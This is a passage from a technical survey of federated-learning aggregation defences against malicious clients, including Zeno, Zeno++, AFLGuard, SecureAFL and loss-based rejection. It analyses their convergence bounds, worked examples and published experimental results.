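At $b = 12$ the factor is 1/8, the same factor by which averaging eight honest gradients reduces their variance. Dropping four more updates raises the factor to 2.5, which makes the guaranteed error 20 times larger. The bound is pessimistic, because averaging four honest updates picked at random would give a variance of only $V/4$.

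In experiments in an earlier version of the Zeno paper, training went better with a larger $b$, contrary to what the bound suggests. Xie and colleagues explain that a larger $b$ filtered out more potentially harmful updates. A server that doesn't know $q$ therefore has good reason to err on the high side when setting $b$. This discards some honest updates, but a $b$ that is too low can let in an update of any size.

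That waste occurs in every round, even when nobody attacks. With $b = 16$ and 20 honest clients, Zeno discards 16 honest updates per round, all of them false positives. Xie and colleagues accept both false positives and false negatives. The goal in their conference slides is to converge "regardless of false negative", meaning even if the server keeps some malicious updates.

### What one honest client is enough for

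Zeno needs only one honest client in the sense that its theorem holds for any $q$ below $m$, and the honest client can be a different one in each round. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), whose later defence *FedGreed* also ranks clients by loss, point out that the server can meet this condition itself by adding a trusted client that trains on its own clean data.

Zeno still requires the server to choose $b$, the number of malicious clients it guards against. To be safe against 19 malicious clients among 20, the server has to set $b = 19$ and adopt a single update in each round. If 19 clients are malicious, the error factor is 1, so the guarantee is about as good as for training on one client's batches. With 20 honest clients and $b = 0$, the factor would be 0.05. If the server sets $b = 19$ and all 20 clients are honest, the factor is 400, and the server discards 95% of their updates.

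The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the server will adopt the honest client's update. If a malicious update scores higher, the server uses that one instead, which is harmless by the theorem's standard because the malicious update also lowers the loss. The guarantee therefore covers only ordinary loss, and a backdoored update can score well on that.

### A gap in the proof

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the theorem's proof. The proof treats $f_r$ as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model, but the estimate is biased because the server chooses that model for doing well on the same sample. Drawing the sample late stops clients from tailoring their updates to it, but an update can still fit the sample by luck, and the server will then rank it higher.

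A variation on the two-parameter example shows that the theorem can fail as a result. Suppose each training example is either (4, 0) or (−4, 0) with equal probability, and its loss is half its squared distance from $x$. The true loss is then $\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 + 8$, the same as before apart from a constant. One client is honest and has enough data to send almost exactly (2, 0). The other client is malicious and sends (−20, 0). The server sets $b = 1$ and scores both updates on a single example.

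- If the example is (−4, 0), the honest update scores 1.178 and the malicious one −14.2. The server adopts the honest update, and the true loss falls by 0.38.
- If the example is (4, 0), the malicious update moves the model exactly onto it and scores 1.8, while the honest update scores −0.42. The server adopts the malicious update, and the true loss rises by 6.

On average the loss rises by 2.81, although the theorem guarantees a fall of about 0.18. The malicious client didn't need to know which example the server would draw.

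This undermines the remark by Xie and colleagues that a single evaluation example is enough in theory, which they based on the absence of the variance of $f_r$ from their bound. The earlier version of their paper had a term for the variation between evaluation samples, and it required a much heavier penalty, at least $\rho = 0.045$ in this example. With that penalty, the malicious update scores −16 on the unlucky example and the honest one scores −0.60, so the server correctly prefers the honest update. Molodtsov and colleagues include an error term in the bound for their own method that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of evaluation examples.

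It makes sense for a server with 100 root examples to score every update on all of them. The server then reuses the same examples in every round, whereas Zeno draws fresh ones, but clients still never see them. The extra computation is modest because scoring requires running the model but not training it. With 20 clients, each round takes 2,000 evaluations, plus 100 for the current model.

### Clients with unlike data

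The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Xie and colleagues also give a result for clients whose data differ. In that case, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink with more rounds is of the order of

$$\frac{b}{m} + \frac{b^2(m-q)}{m^2(m-b)}$$

With $m = 20$ and $b = q = 12$, the two parts are 0.6 and 0.36. Both are zero only if the server drops no clients. This makes sense because a dropped client may be the only one with a certain kind of data, and averaging more of the other clients' updates doesn't make up for the missing data.

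The result still requires an unbiased evaluation loss, now with respect to the combined data of all clients. Xie and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming that the server holds the entire training dataset. Their example is volunteer computing, in which a coordinator owns the data and gives separate portions to people who lend their computers. A federated server cannot hold all the training data, and Karimireddy and colleagues object to Zeno for this reason.

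In theory, a small sample is enough if it is drawn fairly from all the clients' data. Molodtsov and colleagues call even this requirement unrealistic because it undermines the clients' privacy. If the server uses hand-collected or public examples instead, it measures a somewhat different loss, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno in 2018 and 2019 on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, batches of 100 images per client and a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The server scored updates on only four images per round. Xie and colleagues compared Zeno with a plain average, the median and Krum, and reported training curves averaged over ten runs.

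Without malicious clients, Zeno with $b = 4$ learned as fast as the plain average, and Krum was slightly slower. In the other tests, malicious clients trained on flipped labels, with every label $l$ replaced by $9 - l$. When 8 of the 20 clients were malicious, Zeno with $b = 9$ did about as well as Krum. When 12 were malicious, Zeno with $b = 16$ did much better than all the other rules, though it learned more slowly than a plain average with no malicious clients. Krum could not be set up for 12 malicious clients because its condition allows at most 8 out of 20.

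That test favors Krum's competitors more than it may seem. Krum ran outside the conditions for which Blanchard and colleagues designed it, while the experimenters knew the true number of malicious clients and set Zeno's $b$ above it. However, Zeno still worked well at $b = 16$, which gives an error factor of 2.5.

A harsher test imitated a hardware fault that flips the signs of numbers. The faulty clients all sent the same sign-reversed gradient. Identical vectors are a particular problem for Krum because it looks for updates that lie close together. In the earlier version of the paper, a similar attack made training with Krum diverge with only 8 of 20 clients malicious. Xie and colleagues report that Zeno learned better than the other rules when most clients were faulty, and that it also worked when each client trained on a separate part of the data.

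Xie and colleagues call Zeno robust to the choice of $\rho$, $b$ and the size of the evaluation sample in the later version of the paper, but in the earlier version they found it sensitive to $\rho$, especially with a malicious majority, unless $\rho$ was below about $\gamma/20$. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Zeno did not beat the other rules with its initial settings. They recommend tuning $\rho$ and the sample size in such cases, but a real server has no labelled attacks to tune against.

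### A less favourable retest

Molodtsov and colleagues tested Zeno on heart recordings from five hospitals, each acting as one client with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The model had to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The evaluation data were 100 recordings from a public collection outside the five hospitals. They measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is close to 0 if the model misses almost every case or raises an alarm for almost every healthy person. The table gives the G-mean for some of the methods, including BANT, the defence they propose.

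| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 60% malicious | Reversed average, 80% malicious | Hidden in normal variation, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| BANT | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

Zeno did worse than no defence under all three attacks, even though it had succeeded against flipped labels in 2019. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the number of malicious clients. The evaluation recordings came from outside the hospitals, which breaks Zeno's assumption of an unbiased loss. But BANT succeeded with such data, so the recordings must have contained enough information to separate good updates from bad ones. BANT is a rival method whose developers chose the task, and five clients are very few, but the results do show that Zeno's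 early results may not carry over to a new task.

### Letting the scores decide how many to keep

BANT doesn't require choosing $b$. The server computes how much each update lowers the loss on its clean examples, sets negative values to zero and weights the updates in proportion. Part of each weight carries over from earlier rounds, so that an honest client doesn't lose all its influence after one unlucky batch. But a malicious client can also build up weight by behaving well and still have it when it starts to attack. Partly for this reason, Molodtsov and colleagues have the server ignore any update that would raise the loss in the current round.

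FedGreed keeps Zeno's ranking but lets the loss determine where to stop. The server sorts the clients' models by their loss on its clean data and starts with the best one. It then averages in the next best, and continues as long as each addition lowers the loss of the average. It stops at the first addition that doesn't. The resulting model has a loss on the server's data at least as low as that of any single honest client's model. (A related method by the same group, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group instead, but its guarantee requires a known minimum number of honest clients.)

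Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed with ten clients over 50 rounds, with the malicious clients attacking from the tenth round. When eight of the ten trained on flipped labels and the clients' data were mildly skewed, FedGreed's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.47%, compared with 9.35% for plain averaging and 6.27% for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. Without an attack, both FedGreed and plain averaging reached about 64%.

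FedGreed did much worse when the clients' data were strongly skewed and malicious clients added random noise to their updates. With three such clients among ten, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, fell to 19.39%, while Multi-Krum reached 79.83%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a model trained on one or two classes does badly on the server's balanced data, so honest models can have losses as high as those of noisy ones, in which case the ranking no longer separates them.

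Even FedGreed's good results depended on having a lot of clean data. The server held half of each standard test set, which for CIFAR-10 was 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training. With only 100 root examples, the scores would be much noisier, and FedGreed would more often start from the wrong model or stop too early.

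## Accepting or refusing updates as they arrive: Zeno++

Zeno ranks a full set of updates, so the server has to wait for the slowest client in every round. Suppose nine clients need one minute per update and a tenth needs ten. A server that waits for everyone updates the model once every ten minutes. In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and sends the new model back to that client, so it applies 91 updates in the same ten minutes. But updates can be out of date when they arrive. The tenth client computed its update on a model that is now 90 updates old, and a step that would have lowered that model's loss may not lower the current model's.

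Xie and colleagues adapted Zeno to this setting in Zeno++, presented at ICML in 2020. The server can't rank a single update, and collecting several first wouldn't help, because one fast malicious client could have sent them all. The server also can't set Zeno's $b$, the number of updates to drop, because the harm depends on how many updates malicious clients send, not on how many such clients there are. Zeno++ therefore tests each update on its own against a fixed threshold, and it works without identifying the client that sent the update.

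### From the descent score to a quick test

Xie and colleagues first describe a prototype, Zeno+. When a gradient $u$ arrives, the server draws fresh clean examples, computes its own gradient on them and rescales $u$ to the length of that gradient. It then computes Zeno's descent score for the rescaled gradient $g$ and accepts it if the score is at least $-\gamma\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The tolerance $\epsilon$ lets slightly negative scores pass, so the server rejects fewer honest updates but also accepts more malicious ones.

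Zeno+ is expensive because the server has to compute a gradient and then run the changed model on the sample for every update that arrives. Xie and colleagues considered it too slow to test. Zeno++ avoids most of this work by approximating the loss after the update. For a small step, the loss changes roughly in proportion to the slope:

$$f_r(x - \gamma g) \approx f_r(x) - \gamma\,\langle \nabla f_r(x), g\rangle$$

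Here $f_r$ is again the loss on the clean sample, $\nabla f_r(x)$ is its gradient at the current model, and $\langle a, b\rangle$ is the dot product of two vectors. Substituting this into the descent score cancels the two $f_r(x)$ terms and leaves

$$\text{Score}(g, x) \approx \gamma\,\langle \nabla f_r(x), g\rangle - \rho\,\|g\|^2$$

The server no longer has to run the changed model at all. Once it has its own gradient, it can score an update with one dot product, and it can reuse the same gradient for several updates. The full procedure is:

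1. The server keeps a validation gradient $v$, which it computed on a batch of clean examples at a recent version of the model.
2. When a client sends $u$, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, giving $g = u\,\|v\|/\|u\|$.
3. If $\gamma\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$, the server moves the model from $x$ to $x - \gamma g$. Otherwise it discards the update and waits for the next one.
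4. After every $k$ steps of the model, or sooner if it is idle, the server computes a new $v$ on a fresh batch in the background.

With batches of 128 examples and $k = 10$, the server computes gradients for 12.8 examples per step on average, a tenth as many as a client does for one update. Xie and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to the number of clients, so that ideally each client reports once between refreshes.

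The two-parameter example from the section on Zeno shows how close the approximation is. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, the model is at (2, 0) and $v$ is (2, 0). An honest client sends (1.5, 1), which the server rescales to (1.66, 1.11). The approximation predicts a fall in loss of 0.333, and the actual fall is 0.313. The prediction is too large because it ignores the upward curve of the loss.

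Rescaling also changes how the server treats overlong updates. Zeno gave the update (38, 0) a negative score because of its length. Zeno++ shortens it to (2, 0) and accepts it, which is harmless because its direction was right.

### The test as a limit on direction

After rescaling, $g$ and $v$ have the same length, so $\langle v, g\rangle = \|v\|^2 \cos(v, g)$. The test becomes

$$\gamma\|v\|^2\cos(v, g) - \rho\|v\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

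and dividing by $\gamma\|v\|^2$ gives

$$\cos(v, g) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

Zeno++ therefore accepts an update if its cosine similarity with the server's gradient is high enough. Since all rescaled updates are equally long, the penalty $\rho$ no longer lowers the scores of long updates more than short ones, and only raises the similarity threshold by $\rho/\gamma$.

Xie and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, which makes the threshold $0.02 - 0.1/\|v\|^2$. It depends heavily on the length of $v$:

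| Length of $v$ | Cosine threshold | Distance the model moves per accepted update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −1.09 | 0.03 |

The threshold is positive only while $\|v\|^2$ is above 5. Below that, the server accepts some updates that point slightly against its own gradient. When $\|v\|^2$ falls below about 0.098, the threshold drops below −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity, so every update passes, even one that exactly reverses $v$. Each update then moves the model by at most 0.031, and by the server's estimate no accepted update can raise the loss by more than $\gamma\epsilon = 0.01$, but many such updates in a row can still do damage.

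The sign of the threshold also determines whether random noise passes the test. In a model with many parameters, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. For the classifier with 1,663,370 parameters in the first section, the cosine similarity between a random vector and $v$ would typically be within 0.001 of zero. So noise would nearly always fail the test when $\|v\|$ is 10 and nearly always pass when $\|v\|$ is 2.

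Gradients usually shrink as training progresses, so this test tends to become more lenient towards the end. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ prevents this and keeps the threshold at 0.02. Xie and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ made little difference, while a larger $\rho$ or $k$ slowed training. But they measured how long training took to reach a fixed loss, which is little evidence of how well the server can protect a nearly finished model.

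### What the convergence theorem covers

Xie and colleagues prove a bound for smooth losses, including those of neural networks with smooth components. It relies on three constants:

- $V_1$ is an upper limit on the squared length of both the true gradient $\nabla F$ and the validation gradient.
- $V_2$ is a lower limit on the squared length of the validation gradient, which must never be zero.
- $V_3$ is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between the two gradients at any model.

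If $\gamma$ is small enough and $\rho \ge \alpha\sqrt{\gamma}\,V_1/V_2$ for some $\alpha > 0$, then after $T$ accepted updates

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_{t-1})\|^2 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x_0) - F(x_*)]}{\alpha\sqrt{\gamma}\,T} + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha}\,O(k^2V_1 + V_3 + \epsilon)$$

where $x_*$ is the best possible model. As in Zeno's bound, the left side is the average squared slope of the loss during training. The first term on the right shrinks with more updates. The second doesn't, and it grows with the age of $v$, the tolerance $\epsilon$ and $V_3$.

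The bound does not include the number of malicious clients or the delay of their updates, because every accepted update has passed the same test. But it counts only accepted updates, so it does not limit how long the server might wait for one.

$V_3$ expresses the assumption that the server's data resemble the clients'. It has two parts, the random error from using a limited batch and any systematic difference between the two datasets. A larger batch reduces only the first, so a server with unrepresentative data can't meet a strict limit on $V_3$ by collecting more of the same kind of data.

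Even with perfectly matched data, the guarantee is weak. With the experimental settings, the condition on $\rho$ makes the factor $\sqrt{\gamma}/\alpha$ at least $\gamma V_1/(\rho V_2)$, which is 50 or more. The bracket in the proof contains at least $V_1/2$, so the second term of the bound is at least $25V_1$. The theorem already assumes that the squared slope never exceeds $V_1$, so the bound adds nothing. Raising $\rho$ tightens the bound, but with $\epsilon = 0$ no update can pass once $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$, and even at $\rho = \gamma$ the second term is at least $V_1/2$.

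Xie and colleagues also state that the right side shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ if $\gamma = 1/(LT)$, with $L$ as in Zeno's theorem. This claim requires a fixed $\alpha$, which makes $\rho/\gamma$ grow like $\sqrt{T}$. In a long enough run, the cosine threshold then exceeds 1 and the server rejects every update. An earlier version of the paper described the theorems as proofs of convergence to an optimum or a critical point, but the published version calls them error bounds. The evidence for Zeno++ therefore comes from its experiments.

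### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, with ten clients. They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as the server's validation data and divided the rest at random among the clients, about 4,750 each. They simulated delay by computing each client's gradient on a model up to 5, 10 or 15 steps old, and averaged the results over ten runs.

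Each step in Zeno++ has the length of the server's own gradient and a direction that has passed a check against that gradient, so Xie and colleagues tested whether the server was in effect training only on its own data. They trained a "server-only" model on just the 2,500 validation images, with the learning rate tuned to favour this model. It performed badly and Zeno++ did much better, so the clients' updates must have contributed information that the server's images lacked.

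The other baseline was Kardam, which Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*. Kardam uses no server data. It measures how much a client's gradient has changed relative to the change in the model, and rejects gradients that have changed unusually fast. The server must be able to identify which client sent each gradient, and the method assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

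Without an attack, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended asynchronous training and faster than Kardam. In the main attack, malicious clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10. With four malicious clients, Zeno++ learned nearly as fast as undefended training did without an attack. With eight, it slowed down but made reasonable progress, while undefended training and Kardam failed.

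Kardam rejected all the malicious gradients but also about 99% of the honest ones, and it did worse than the server-only model. But four malicious clients in ten is already above Kardam's limit of a third, so the attack results are weak evidence of how it performs under the conditions it was designed for.

Zeno++ also rejected about 50% of honest gradients. The threshold in these experiments never exceeded 0.02, so about half of all honest gradients had a cosine similarity with $v$ below 0.02. Honest gradients probably agreed with $v$ so little because the server and the clients each estimated the gradient from only 128 images, often at different versions of the model.

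This leaves little room for telling honest clients from malicious ones. Reversing a gradient reverses the sign of its cosine similarity, so if the threshold were exactly zero and the server rejected half of the honest gradients, it would accept about half of the reversed ones. Xie and colleagues report that Zeno++ filtered out most harmful gradients, so the small amount that $\rho$ adds to the threshold probably matters a great deal.

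These conditions favoured Zeno++ because the validation images came from the same pool as the clients' data, the clients' data were IID, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

### Later asynchronous defences

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *AFLGuard* that delays and mismatched data can make honest updates point away from the server's, so requiring a positive cosine similarity rejects too many of them. AFLGuard instead accepts an update $u$ without rescaling it if

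$$\|u - v\| \le \lambda\|v\|$$

where $v$ is the server's own update and $\lambda$ controls the strictness. Fang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.5$ or 1.8, depending on the dataset. An update of the same length as $v$ and at right angles to it lies 1.41 times $\|v\|$ away, so it passes. At $\lambda = 1.8$, an update of that length passes if its cosine similarity is at least −0.62. Any update more than 2.8 times as long as $v$ fails, whichever way it points. AFLGuard thus tolerates more disagreement about direction than Zeno++ and relies more on limiting length.

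Fang and colleagues tested both methods with a server that held only 100 clean examples. They simplified Zeno++'s test to accept any update with a positive cosine similarity, without $\rho$ or $\epsilon$. They also tuned $\lambda$ on another 200 clean examples with the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server might not have.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested both methods in *SecureAFL*, which proposes a defence that uses no server data. The table gives both studies' results on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. For each study, the first two columns show the test error rate and the third shows the success rate of a backdoor attack. The adaptive attacks were tailored to a defence.

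| Method | Fang: no attack | Fang: adaptive | Fang: backdoor | Gao: no attack | Gao: adaptive | Gao: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Zeno++ | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| AFLGuard | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SecureAFL | – | – | – | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

AFLGuard was far better than Zeno++ in the first study, but Zeno++ had slightly lower error in the second. Differences in the server's data probably explain much of this discrepancy. Fang and colleagues drew half of the server's examples from a single class, while Gao and colleagues sampled them evenly from the clients' data. When Fang and colleagues used a representative sample on MNIST, both methods had a test error of 0.05 without an attack, and their errors differed by at most 0.02 under attack. AFLGuard's clearest advantage is therefore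 its tolerance of unrepresentative server data.

AFLGuard also tolerates an outdated reference better than Zeno++ does. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues varied how long the server kept its update before refreshing it, from 10 to 200 steps. AFLGuard's error hardly changed, while Zeno++ resisted the adaptive attack only up to 80 steps.

Neither method stopped the backdoor in the second study, although both had stopped a different one in the first. On a regression task with driving data, Zeno++'s error became infinite under three of the four attacks, while AFLGuard's stayed finite under all four.

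SecureAFL needs no clean examples because it compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. When an update arrives, the server checks whether it differs too much from the client's last one, relative to how much the model has changed. It then uses the other clients' earlier updates to estimate what each would send for the current model, and takes the median of these estimates and, if it passed the check, the new update.

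In most of the tests, SecureAFL had a lower test error than both older methods, and it usually kept backdoor success rates below 0.10. However, its estimates are rough, and on Fashion-MNIST their error late in training was still 59% of the length of the true update. SecureAFL also requires the server to know which client sent each update, and its guarantee requires an honest majority because the server takes a median. Zeno++ has neither requirement. This is a reason to prefer Zeno++ or AFLGuard when clients can easily create new identities, provided that the server can get clean data.

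*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) calls server-held data a strong assumption and a privacy problem. It instead proposes Catalyst, which groups similar updates. Gao and colleagues classify Catalyst as semi-asynchronous because its server waits for a batch of updates.

In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between clients' data and devices undermine two common kinds of evidence, the similarity between models and the consistency of updates over time. If they are right, the problem affects Zeno++ and AFLGuard, which compare each update with the server's, and SecureAFL, which compares each client's updates with its earlier ones.

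## Removing updates that raise validation error or loss

Zeno and Zeno++ judge an update by how it would change the current model if applied alone. The server can also judge an update by aggregating the round's updates with and without it, then comparing the two resulting models on the server's validation data. Fang and colleagues proposed two defences of this kind alongside their attacks, adapting both from older methods for cleaning training data.

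### From training examples to client updates

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies attackers who send emails meant to spoil a spam filter's training. One of its defences, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each email affects training and leaves out those that do a lot of harm. TRIM, a later method by Jagielski and colleagues, instead searches the whole training set for the subset of a given size, and the model fitted to it, that together give the lowest loss. It treats every example outside the subset as malicious.

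A federated server can't use either method because it has no access to the clients' training examples, so Fang and colleagues applied the same idea to updates. Testing an update also takes less computation than testing a training example, because the server only has to aggregate again instead of training another model.

### Leaving out one client at a time

Fang and colleagues call their first defence Error Rate based Rejection (ERR). The server already has an aggregation rule, such as Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, and adds these steps to each round:

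1. It aggregates all the updates and measures the resulting model's error rate on the validation dataset, $E_A$.
2. For each client $i$, it aggregates everyone else's updates and measures that model's error rate, $E_{B_i}$.
3. It computes the client's error impact, $E_A - E_{B_i}$. A positive value means that the combined model is worse with the client than without it.
4. It removes the $c$ clients with the largest impacts, where $c$ is the most malicious clients it expects, and aggregates the rest.

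Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) follows the same steps but uses cross-entropy loss instead of the error rate. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the validation examples, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer. A third option, Union, removes every client that either ERR or LFR would remove, so it removes between $c$ and $2c$ clients.

With 100 clients, the server has to evaluate 101 models in every round. ERR and LFR score each client as if it acted alone, which is a weakness when malicious clients work together. TRIM would look for the best combination of clients to remove, but there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 of 100 clients.

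### The test on MNIST

Fang and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. There were 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the data were non-IID with $q = 0.5$. The server knew that $c$ was 20 and held 100 validation examples drawn from the test set. Fang and colleagues ran one attack designed against Krum and one against the trimmed mean. The attackers knew only the data and updates of the clients they controlled. The table gives the test error rate.

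| Attack designed against | Server's rule | Rule alone | With ERR | With LFR | With Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Krum | Median | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Median | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

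Without an attack, the error was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median, and none of the three defences changed these errors.

LFR completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, whether the server used the trimmed mean or the median. ERR barely helped the trimmed mean and raised the median's error from 0.19 to 0.25. Against the attack on Krum, no defence brought Krum's error below 0.48, and all of them slightly increased the error of the other two rules.

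A server doesn't know which attack it will face, so the worse result for each rule matters most. That result is 0.18 for the trimmed mean with LFR and 0.19 for the median without any server data. By this measure, the validation data brought almost no benefit, even though they matched the test data and the attackers did not adapt to the defences.

### Why loss usually works better than error rate

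With 100 validation examples, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.01. One client in 100 usually moves the combined model too little to change any answer. Many clients therefore have an error impact of exactly zero, and ERR cannot rank them against each other. If all 100 clients were tied and 20 were malicious, removing 20 at random would on average remove 4 malicious clients and 16 honest ones.

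The loss also reflects changes in the model's confidence. If the probability of the correct digit falls from 0.60 to 0.59, the answer is still correct, but the loss on that image rises from 0.511 to 0.528. Small increases like this across a hundred images can reveal a harmful update even when every answer stays the same.

A few examples can dominate the loss. Suppose one of 100 validation images is mislabelled, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01. An honest update that lowers this probability to 0.005 improves the model but raises the loss on that image by 0.69, which cancels the benefit of raising the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.61 on about 42 other images. Error rate is less sensitive to mislabelled examples, since each one changes it by at most 0.01.

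Later experiments confirm that accuracy on a small validation dataset is an unreliable measure of a client's model. In *FedGraM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of clients' models on 100 CIFAR-10 images in the fifth round of training, with strongly skewed client data and some malicious clients. The accuracies did not separate good models from bad ones well.

Wu and colleagues also retested ERR, which they call RONI, with 500 clients, 10% of them malicious. The server selected 10% of the clients in each round. On CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed data, the attack on the trimmed mean reduced plain averaging to 38.69% accuracy, while ERR reached 74.33%. Under an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the honest ones, ERR reached only 23.33%, compared with 18.00% for plain averaging. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack on the trimmed mean also defeated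 ERR, which reached 21.75%, compared with 19.69% for plain averaging. These figures are the highest accuracies during training, so accuracy may have collapsed later.

FedGraM replaces accuracy with a finer-grained measure that needs only one example per class. A neural network converts each input into an internal vector, its embedding, before choosing a class. The server computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of classes and removes the 30% of models with the highest overall similarity, because they separate the classes least well. On CIFAR-10, FedGraM reached 71.26% accuracy under the attack that ERR failed to stop.

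Wu and colleagues then designed an attack against FedGraM itself, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.04% with nearly even data. Combining the models FedGraM kept with the trimmed mean instead of a plain average raised accuracy to 72.25%. Filtering by a score and then aggregating robustly can work better than either alone, but Fang and colleagues found that some combinations fail.

### How the aggregation rule distorts the scores

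ERR and LFR measure a client's effect only after the aggregation rule has processed its update, so the rule can hide a bad update or make an ordinary one look important. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1$. Four honest clients send updates close to 1 and a malicious client sends −10. The table gives each client's loss impact under plain averaging and under the median.

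| Client | Update | Loss impact, plain average | Loss impact, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | −1.225 | 0.005 |
| Honest | 0.9 | −1.293 | 0.004 |
| Honest | 1.1 | −1.430 | −0.006 |
| Honest | 1.2 | −1.500 | −0.006 |
| Malicious | −10 | 2.420 | 0.005 |

With a plain average, only the malicious client has a positive impact. With the median, it has the same impact as the honest client that sent 0.8, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of the middle. The median has already limited the damage, so removing the wrong client does no harm in this round, but the score no longer shows how bad an update is.

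Krum distorts the scores more because it adopts a single client's update. Leaving out any other client usually changes nothing, so almost every client has an impact of zero. The chosen client's impact is the difference in error or loss between its model and the one Krum would choose next. An honest client can therefore receive the highest impact in the round just because the runner-up was slightly better. If several malicious clients send similar updates, the runner-up is probably malicious too, and the chosen client's impact is close to zero. This probably explains why ERR and LFR helped so little against the attack on Krum.

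The scores are more informative with the trimmed mean. It discards extreme values, but each malicious value it discards leaves in an honest one that it would otherwise have discarded, and this shifts the average. In the attack on the trimmed mean, the malicious clients shift most parameters in a harmful direction, while an honest client's effects are mixed. Over thousands of parameters, this difference adds up enough to show in the loss, which fits LFR's success against this attack.

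### What it costs to remove honest clients

Even when nobody attacked, ERR and LFR each removed 20 honest clients in every round, and Union removed at least as many. The test error stayed the same to two decimal places, so on MNIST the remaining clients' data were enough.

Fang and colleagues attribute the higher errors under attack to the removal of honest clients. Since the same removals did not raise the error without an attack, the harm probably came from the larger share of malicious clients among those that remained. If all 20 removed clients are honest, the malicious share rises from 20% to 25%. Random removals would leave it at about 20% on average, so ERR may have removed honest clients disproportionately when it made the median worse.

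Removing updates can do more harm in other tasks. Fang and colleagues warn that their defences make the model slower to learn from new data, because an update based on such data can look malicious. If one hospital treats a disease that the validation dataset doesn't cover, the server can't measure how much the hospital's update helps the model recognise that disease. It still measures any small loss of accuracy on the other diseases, so it may remove the hospital's updates round after round.

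### When the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious

ERR and LFR need a value for $c$, as Zeno needs one for $b$, and a wrong guess has the same costs.

Even if the server knows how many clients are malicious overall, it cannot know how many of them it will select in a given round, because selection is random. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten per round, it will select two malicious clients on average, but more than two in about a third of rounds. Setting $c = 2$ will therefore often remove too few clients.

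*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* avoids this choice by letting the losses divide the clients into two groups:

1. The server measures the loss of each client's model on its trusted data.
2. It starts with two group centres, one at the lowest loss and one at the highest.
3. It assigns each client to the nearer centre, following a standard method called 2-means clustering.
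4. It averages the models in the low-loss group, with equal weights, and ignores the others.

The server measures each model directly, so no aggregation rule can distort the scores. For example, if five models have losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 2.1 and 2.4, the server keeps the three with the lowest losses.

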